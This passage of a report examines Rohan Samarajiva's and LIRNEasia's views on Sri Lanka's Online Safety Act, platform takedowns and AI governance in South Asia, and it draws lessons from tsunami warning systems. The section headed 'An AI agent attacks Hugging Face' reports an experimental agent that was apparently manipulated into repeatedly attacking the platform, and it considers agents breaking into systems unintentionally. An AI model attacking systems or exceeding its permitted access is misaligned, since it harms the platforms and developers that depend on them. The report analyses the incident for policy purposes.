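Ranasinghe returned to the subject in November 2025, according to LIRNEasia's *Online Safety*. People could sue for defamation in the civil courts, including over online posts, long before the Act, and Ranasinghe wanted those courts to grant faster injunctions instead of leaving defamation to criminal cases. This would threaten free speech less, but even a fast injunction may come too late for a viral post.

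### Asking instead of ordering

Samarajiva had already written in 2023 that the solution was to work with platforms on technical means of quick takedown. The 2025 article describes how this might work:

1. A user complains to a small unit inside SL-CERT, the national cybersecurity agency, or inside the telecom regulator.
2. The unit's staff screen the complaint and send it to the platform through a "green-channel", a priority line for such requests.
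3. The platform removes the post and uses its algorithms to deal with content that is spreading virally.
4. Anyone who thinks a takedown was arbitrary can appeal to a Sri Lankan court or review body.

A platform's algorithms can compute a digital fingerprint of a photograph or video and use it to catch copies as people upload them, which a magistrate can't do. This makes the proposal a good fit for intimate images, the harm that the government talked about most. It is less suited to rumours and incitement, because people can reword them, and because a person or program has to understand them in Sinhala or Tamil before deciding whether to remove them.

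In March 2018, mobs attacked Muslims' homes, shops and mosques around Kandy, Sri Lanka, while social media posts in Sinhala called for violence. Sri Lankan activists had been reporting such posts, but Facebook had too few moderators who could read Sinhala and left many of the posts up. The government blocked Facebook and several other services for about a week, lifting the block after Facebook officials met the president's staff and promised to act against hate speech. In 2020, Facebook apologised for its part in the violence.

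A priority line alone would have done little good in 2018, because complaints were already reaching Facebook and it lacked the staff to deal with them. The company also seems to have paid more attention once it lost access to its Sri Lankan users. Cooperation may therefore need some threat behind it, though blocking a whole platform is a very crude threat that also cuts people off from news and their families.

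Samarajiva and Ranasinghe recognise part of this problem, writing that platforms employ a "minuscule" number of people, in distant places, to deal with users' complaints. Meta's policy head for Sri Lanka also covers Mongolia and Central Asia, which suggests that the country is a low priority for the company. Software now handles Sinhala better than it did in 2018, so moderation should be cheaper, but the company still decides whether to pay for it. The best reason to expect cooperation is that a competent unit would save the platform work by filtering out weak complaints. Nobody has tried this in Sri Lanka on the scale Samarajiva proposes.

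The unit could also become a tool for censorship. In 2024, Samarajiva criticised the telecom regulator for being too exposed to political control. A minister could press the unit's staff to request the removal of an embarrassing post, and a company with little at stake in Sri Lanka might simply agree. The right of appeal helps only if users learn that the government asked for the removal. Samarajiva has suggested that phone companies publish broad outlines of government requests for data, and a similar rule would make sense here, though the 2025 article does not propose one. A Sri Lankan court that ordered a platform to restore a post would also find it hard to make a foreign company obey.

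### Repeal, revision or neither

The International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers, wanted to go further than Samarajiva. Its *Observations, Comments, and Recommendations on the Online Safety Act, 2024* (2025), sent to the government's review committee, called for the Act to be repealed or substantially revised. The organisation shared his concerns about vague offences and the powers the Act gives its commission. According to Daily FT's *ICJ urges Govt. to scrap Online Safety Act*, it also objected to the severity of the punishments and to the Act's effect on transgender people.

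The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, recommended reforms in August 2025. A month later it argued for repealing the Act in *GNI Recommendations on the Online Safety Act and the Need for Repeal* (2025). Its corporate members would benefit from repeal, so the jurists' criticism is stronger independent support for Samarajiva's objections. Neither group's criticism is evidence that his takedown unit would work. He would keep an Online Safety Act, but without section 12, the commission or the section 23 route.

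The government that passed the Act began revising it almost at once. Cabinet approved amendments in February 2024, Wijedasa reported in *Amendments to Online Safety Act in progress, experts weigh in*. The government gazetted the resulting bill that July. According to the Sunday Times' *Online Safety Bill Amended*, the bill would have covered publishing pornographic images without consent. It would also have repealed the offence of outraging religious feelings. The changes were still only proposals in August 2025, when a new government asked for public comments. The governing party, the NPP, had promised in its manifesto to remove the Act's restrictions on free expression.

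Meanwhile, the opposition MP Ravi Karunanayake had introduced a bill to repeal the whole Act. The House approved its second reading on 23 June 2026 and sent it to a Legislative Standing Committee, according to Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Business of the House for June 23, 2026* (2026). But later that week, Citizen News' *President Announces Plans to Revise Online Safety Act* reported that President Anura Kumara Dissanayake had told Parliament the government would not enforce the Act in its existing form and was preparing a revised law that would protect freedom of expression.

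There is no sign that Parliament had completed the repeal by early December 2026. In a Daily FT interview published on 27 November, *Concerns on civil liberties, digitalisation, and AI*, the researcher Sanjana Hattotuwa still listed the Act among the laws critics were contesting. The president's promise also leaves a gap, because a private complainant can go to a magistrate under section 24 without waiting for the government to appoint a commission. All six cases that Samarajiva and Ranasinghe counted had begun that way.

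## What has he said about AI, and do global debates about its risks and rules fit South Asia?

Samarajiva has said much less about AI than about phone networks or online speech, and most of his comments on it concern public services. The fullest known are from a Sri Lankan television interview that LIRNEasia's *AI for good* (2024) summarises. He distinguished narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which would handle most tasks a person can. He then discussed two uses of narrow AI, flood forecasting and the search for new antibiotics.

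### Forecasting floods

Google's system for the Ganges maps flood risk using rainfall forecasts, river levels and records of past floods. Systems like this usually work in two stages. First, a model learns from years of records how the water level at a river gauge responds to rain and to the levels upstream. Given today's readings and a new rainfall forecast, it predicts the level at that gauge over the next few days. The second stage uses the height of the ground, or satellite images from the last time the river was that high, to turn the predicted level into a map that shows officials which villages to warn.

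Samarajiva said that similar work had begun on the Kalu and Kelani rivers in Sri Lanka, where the teams were still collecting data and training their models. The Kelani is only about 145 km long, so rain in the hills reaches the suburbs of Colombo quickly. Gauges far upstream on the Ganges can give days of notice, but a forecast for the Kelani depends more on predicting the rain itself, which is harder. Any such model will be less reliable for a flood bigger than those in its records. He hoped that Sri Lankans would benefit soon, though LIRNEasia's summary has no accuracy figures or launch date.

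His medical example was halicin, a compound that researchers at MIT identified in 2020. They trained a model on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested against *E. coli*, then used it to pick promising candidates from about 6,000 existing compounds. Halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, killed several kinds of bacteria in the laboratory. Samarajiva acknowledged that it needed a lot more work.

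These interests grew out of his research on phone records. In about spring 2018, Samarajiva described "a natural progression from big data to AI" in a post welcoming Microsoft's attention to AI ethics. In mid-2017 he had called for "fit-for-purpose" regulation of big data, including algorithms. He warned that governments would not use big data well if "utopian hype and dystopian scare mongering" dominated the discussion.

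### Compromise, jobs and data centres

That August, a colleague asked on Facebook whether robots could go into politics. Samarajiva replied in a post for LIRNEasia (2017) that the question was really about AI and the robot's body was irrelevant. He said democratic governments have to work out compromises, and gave the example of a long fight over a private medical university that the government doctors' union wanted to close. He thought AI could devise a compromise but was unlikely to find one that everyone accepted, because listening and dealing with unstated concerns were not its strengths.

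Later research counts somewhat against this prediction. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported that people in Britain discussing divisive political questions tended to prefer group statements drafted by AI to those written by human mediators. But the participants had much less at stake than a union fighting to close a university.

He has also looked at what AI needs to work. In December 2024 he opened a LIRNEasia forum on data for AI and chaired its energy panel, where he suggested that inefficient appliances make poorer households pay more for electricity. Daily FT's *Data, AI, and Sri Lanka's future* (2024) reports that LIRNEasia was studying more than 4,000 households to build a dataset on the subject. According to a summary by LIRNEasia's Lakmali Perera, in February 2026 Samarajiva questioned whether Sri Lanka could become a regional data-centre hub, given the infrastructure it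 would need and the cost to a government short of money. Such a hub would be intended partly to meet demand for AI services.

Searches for Samarajiva's name with AI law or the EU AI Act found no statement by him on either. He gave an interview about technology and the future of work in October 2021, but LIRNEasia's *Rohan Samarajeewa Archives* record only the topic. He does not discuss catastrophic risk in any of the comments above, but his posts fill 182 pages of LIRNEasia's website, so he may have written about it somewhere. His doubts about the GDPR suggest he would also be sceptical of copying European AI law, but this is an inference.

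### What his colleagues propose

LIRNEasia's detailed positions on AI law come from Merl Chandana, who leads its team on data, algorithms and policy. In *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance*, an interview with Munasinghe (2025), he argued that AI is already a concern for Sri Lanka because businesses and services in health, retail, transport and finance use it. He wants the country to begin with soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes without legal penalties, and to apply the laws it already has. Doing so would show what gaps new legislation might need to fill.

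If a bank's software refused someone a loan without human involvement, the applicant could ask for a review under the Data Protection Act and then appeal to the Data Protection Authority. If an online shop charged people more because its software guessed they were vulnerable, the Consumer Affairs Authority could treat this as an unfair trade practice. For government systems, Chandana suggests using the Right to Information Act to require disclosure, and creating a public register, like Britain's, of where the state uses AI and for what purpose. He also cites the constitution's guarantee of equality.

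A serious weakness of this approach is that the minister has not yet set a start date for the duties in the Data Protection Act. Chandana calls the approach soft law, but most of the protection would come from binding statutes like this one. The constitution wouldn't protect the applicant either, because Sri Lankans can bring fundamental rights cases only against the state, and the lender in the example is a private bank. Until the Act's duties take effect, the applicant would have to rely mostly on the bank's goodwill.

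Chandana thinks the existing arrangements are inadequate. He wants an official national AI strategy to replace the draft, a coordinating committee whose members have time for the job, and a short set of ethical principles. He also wants training for judges, lawyers and regulators, which any AI law would require.

In November 2025, LIRNEasia's chief executive, Helani Galpaya, sat on a panel in New Delhi about putting AI safety into practice, particularly through AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to study and test AI systems. The event also launched a report on such institutes for the Global South, according to LIRNEasia (2025), which does not report what Galpaya argued.

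### Should South Asia copy the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Chandana argues against copying it, saying that technology moves faster than legislation and that Sri Lanka lacks the staff to enforce such a law. The EU had to rework its plans when generative AI arrived.

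Neighbouring governments have made a similar choice. *AI Governance in South Asia* (Mohanty, 2026) found that India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan had no separate AI law and no immediate plans for one. All five had published at least a draft AI strategy and were relying on existing laws and guidelines. The survey leaves out Pakistan, and Chandana commented on a draft, so it is not fully independent of his view. It also can't show that the governments chose well, because a government that lacks regulators and wants investment might avoid an AI law even if its citizens needed one.

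In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), two former Bangladeshi civil servants, compared what four governments had promised with what they had built.

| Country | Plan | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | A policy from early 2026 with seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk AI | A planned data authority will probably start with about a dozen officials, most with no background in machine learning |
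| Ghana | A 2023 strategy with a Responsible AI Office | The cabinet approved the strategy in February 2026, but the office does not exist |
| Rwanda | A 2023 policy with a Responsible AI Office, costing USD 76.5 million over five years | The office has not opened |
| Indonesia | A 2020 strategy with an AI Ethics Council | The council does not exist |

Despite the article's title, all four plans are policies or strategies, not laws. They show that governments often fail to create the bodies they announce, which is a good reason to doubt that a European-style law would work. But a law can give an agency a budget and powers that a strategy can't, and these cases don't test whether that would help. The article also reports that Rwanda had raised only USD 1.2 million as of 2023, but Rwanda approved the policy that same year.

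The European figures in the same article are stronger evidence. The EU has long experience of regulating and an AI Office with about 140 staff, yet only eight of its 27 member states had formally named their national enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. The technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were also late. A country with a much smaller civil service would probably do worse.

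But Chowdhury and Das do not want developing countries to wait. They point to biased credit decisions, deepfakes used against women, and facial recognition without legal authority. They recommend one well-funded regulator with real powers, government databases that can exchange information, training for officials before they use AI, and a focus on two or three sectors.

The best objection to the soft-law approach is that, without binding rules, people depend on choices made by foreign companies. Mohanty describes South Asia's reliance on foreign AI models, cloud services and chips as a strategic vulnerability. A company abroad decides how thoroughly to test a model in Sinhala, which safeguards to include and when to withdraw it. Guidelines from Colombo give it little reason to decide differently. Companies can also influence the policies. Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed USD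 2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy, which drew on a Google report recommending that the country put cloud services first.

This reply is right about the dependence, but a Sri Lankan copy of the EU AI Act would not end it. A foreign developer can ignore a small regulator or leave the market, the same difficulty Samarajiva sees with orders to social media platforms. Sri Lanka has far more power over the local banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI, because they have staff and assets in the country. A few binding duties on them, such as telling people when software has made an important decision and letting them challenge it, would protect people without requiring the government to inspect foreign models. Banks could then demand better information from their suppliers before buying.

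India is already moving towards a mixture of this kind. According to Mohanty, its guidelines allow for targeted amendments to some laws, and its technology ministry has proposed requiring certain platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. So a government can reject a comprehensive AI law and still impose specific duties.

### An AI agent attacks Hugging Face

The Indian and Sri Lankan proposals mostly concern everyday harms such as bias and unfair pricing. Much of the international debate is about frontier risks, meaning severe harm from the most advanced models. South Asia has few companies that could build such models, so these risks might seem like a problem for other countries.

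An incident in 2026 suggests otherwise. An experimental OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, several times. An agent is an AI system that can plan, use tools and act with little human involvement. According to LIRNEasia (2026), Chandana discussed the attacks on Sri Lankan television that August and warned about what such systems could mean for a country with developing digital infrastructure and limited capacity to regulate. Programmers in Colombo can download models from Hugging Face as easily as those in California, so a successful attack on the platform could affect both.

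Chandana recommended amending Sri Lanka's cybersecurity laws where necessary instead of writing new ones, and teaching digital literacy in schools. He also urged people to think of AI as "normal technology". The phrase comes from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity or the internet, technologies that greatly changed societies but remained under human control. In Chandana's view, treating an AI system as a fully independent actor draws attention away from the people who built and used it.

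In LIRNEasia's account, someone manipulated the agent into attacking, which would fit Chandana's argument well. But an agent might also break into a system without anyone intending it, if it pursued a task in a way its developers had not foreseen. People would still be responsible for building and containing the agent, so Chandana would be right about who should answer for it. His remedy would be harder to apply, though, because Sri Lanka's computer crime law mainly covers deliberate break-ins. An amendment would have to cover failing to contain an agent, and Sri Lanka would still struggle to enforce it against a company abroad.

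The EU has more leverage. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine the companies that provide them. Sri Lankans have no say in what the Commission demands, but they may benefit if this pressure leads companies to contain their agents better everywhere.

### What tsunami warnings can teach

Sri Lanka has had to prepare for a severe danger from abroad before. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. It reached Sri Lanka in about two hours and killed more than 30,000 people there, most of whom had no warning. In a Sinhala article excerpted on his LIRNEasia author page, Samarajiva argues that reducing disaster risk is fundamentally the state's responsibility. He writes that the state was helpless in 2004, but that no other institution could take on the role.

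After the tsunami, LIRNEasia and Sarvodaya, a Sri Lankan community development movement, ran a trial in 32 coastal villages. Staff at a central office sent alerts to volunteers, who had to pass them on to their neighbours. The trial compared five communication technologies, including satellite radios, mobile phones and fixed phones. Some villages also received training, so the researchers could study the effects of preparation as well as equipment.

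The trial had to cover the whole chain because a warning can fail at any point along it. If the central office, the device and the volunteer each work 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, a warning gets through only 73% of the time. Giving the volunteer a second, equally reliable device that fails independently raises this to about 80%. Even perfect equipment could not raise it above 81%, because the people at either end can still fail.

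Warning systems also decay when nothing happens for years. In 2017 Samarajiva posted a Reuters report about Thailand's system, which dates from 2006. A senior official said 70 to 80% of the equipment, about 2,000 pieces, needed attention, and some of it needed new batteries.

False alarms are another difficulty. After a magnitude 8.6 earthquake off Sumatra in April 2012, the Sri Lankan authorities ordered people away from the coast, but no destructive wave came. The order was still sensible. If an evacuation costs Rs. 1 billion and would prevent Rs. 100 billion of harm in a real tsunami, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a tsunami is above 1%. Officials who follow this rule will raise many false alarms, and people may start to ignore warnings.

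Samarajiva adds that early warnings can reduce deaths but can't prevent damage to livelihoods. A fisherman who runs inland survives but may lose his boat. An undated post by an unconfirmed author in LIRNEasia's *algorithms Archives* calls limiting such losses a "grand challenge" for technology policy. The writer complains that a landslide alert for a whole district is no use to residents, who need to know how likely the hill above their own house is to collapse and where to go. Flood forecasting of the kind Samarajiva described on television could help with this. With a day's notice and a detailed map, a shopkeeper can move stock upstairs, although a farmer can't move a rice crop.

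Samarajiva is not known to have compared disasters with AI risk, so these lessons are inferences from his work. A government that waits for a severe AI incident before preparing will probably be as helpless as Sri Lanka was in the 2004 tsunami. Governments need someone to receive warnings about dangerous systems, and instructions specific enough for a hospital or power company to follow. They also have to keep testing these arrangements, even after years without an incident. Since warnings don't protect livelihoods, essential services should be able to keep running when an AI system fails or attacks them. Sri Lanka could do all of this without regulating foreign developers.

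The comparison fails in two ways. Seismologists can detect an earthquake within minutes and use sea gauges to check whether a tsunami is coming, but nobody has a comparable instrument for a dangerous AI system. Nobody has a long record of past AI disasters from which to estimate the odds, either. The rule about when to evacuate is therefore very hard to apply to AI.

The other difference is that AI has developers who can reduce its risks. No law could have stopped the 2004 tsunami, but a company can delay an AI model, test it more thoroughly or keep it off the internet. A country that treated AI only as a natural hazard would accept risks that someone else could reduce. Sri Lanka has little power on its own to make companies reduce them, which makes joint action with other countries more important. In July 2026 the president's adviser on the digital economy, Hans Wijayasuriya, went to Geneva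 for the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Mission News*, published by Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *When the framework doesn't fit*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, calls this dialogue a promising step but argues that small states also need properly funded help to build their capacity.
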